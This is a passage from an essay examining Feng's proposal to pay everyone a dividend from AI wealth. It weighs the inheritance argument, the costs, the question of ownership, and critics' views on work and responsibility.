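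The inheritance argument establishes that AI companies owe something to other people, but not how much. Every invention relies on inherited knowledge, so either the public has a claim on all of them or Feng has to explain why AI is a special case. Thomas Paine met a similar problem in 1797, when he proposed paying every adult from a charge on land. He limited the charge to the value of the unimproved land, so farmers kept the value they had added. It's much harder to separate the inherited part of a language model from the part its engineers added.

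The "excess wealth" is just as hard to identify. If a studio saves a million yuan with AI and competition forces it to cut its prices by the same amount, players benefit but there is no extra profit to distribute. Paying 1,000 yuan a month to each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost 16.8 trillion yuan a year, about 12% of the country's economic output in 2025. A dividend that replaced wages would need far greater gains from AI than anyone has yet measured, though AI would presumably produce such gains in the world Feng describes.

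Guancha mainly objected that a dividend wouldn't change who owns AI. A few companies could control the models, chips and energy while everybody else lived on payments from them. It preferred wide shareholding through pensions and public investment funds, and asked who would tax companies that moved their profits abroad. It also disputed that AI is a public good, since providers can exclude people who don't pay and computing power used by one person isn't available to another. Calling AI public infrastructure would be more accurate, and societies have usually regulated infrastructure such as electricity rather than paid out its profits.

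Feng spoke of original shares, but his proposal, as reported, gives people only the income, while real shares also carry votes and can rise in value. Alaska shows that a government can combine ownership with income payments. The state put part of its oil revenue into a public fund, which owns assets and has paid residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982. But Alaska already owned much of the oil, and no government has a comparable claim on the leading AI models.

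Another scenario, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026), describes "ghost GDP", output that grows while the owners of computing power keep the proceeds and little returns to the economy through wages and spending. A Fudan University commentary on it suggests a more practical case for sharing the wealth. In that world, companies would need people with money to buy what AI makes, whether or not anyone accepted Feng's account of inheritance.

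### Worth without work

Feng answers that society should stop measuring people by what they contribute to production. He writes that people are the purpose of production and never its means. With basic needs met, they could build spaceships, write novels, look after their families or learn a craft that earns nothing, and they would no longer have to prove to others that they are useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that this mattered to him because over the past year he had seen friends who loved their jobs watch AI do weeks of their work in minutes, and they first felt anxious and empty rather than relieved.

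Jie Xin liked the sentiment but called it useless as a plan. Jie Xin compared Feng, a financially secure employer telling people who may lose their jobs that they needn't be useful, to a landlord telling tenants that money doesn't matter. Somebody has to pay, Jie Xin argued, and Feng had named no institution to make them. The criticism is fair, but Jie Xin goes too far in concluding that Feng left the question of distribution unanswered. An equal dividend per head is an answer, even without a tax, fund or agency to carry it out.

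Jie Xin also gave a different account of what remains scarce, arguing that AI can produce a hundred plans and explain which is best, but can't lose money or a career if the plan fails. On this view, people who bear the consequences of a judgement will stay valuable, and AI will replace those whose positions never carried any responsibility.

This identifies something that models lack, but it protects few jobs. One manager can take responsibility for work that once employed a hundred people. An AI company could also promise to compensate customers for its models' mistakes, as insurers do for other risks, and bearing the consequences would then mainly require capital. More people would keep their jobs where the law requires a doctor or engineer to approve each case personally, but because of legislation rather than the market.

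Feng's account of bargaining power also implies that people would do better to secure their shares while companies still have to hire them. Workers won pensions, shorter hours and public insurance partly because they could withhold labour that employers and governments needed. If AI removes that need, people will have less power to demand a dividend just when they depend on one.
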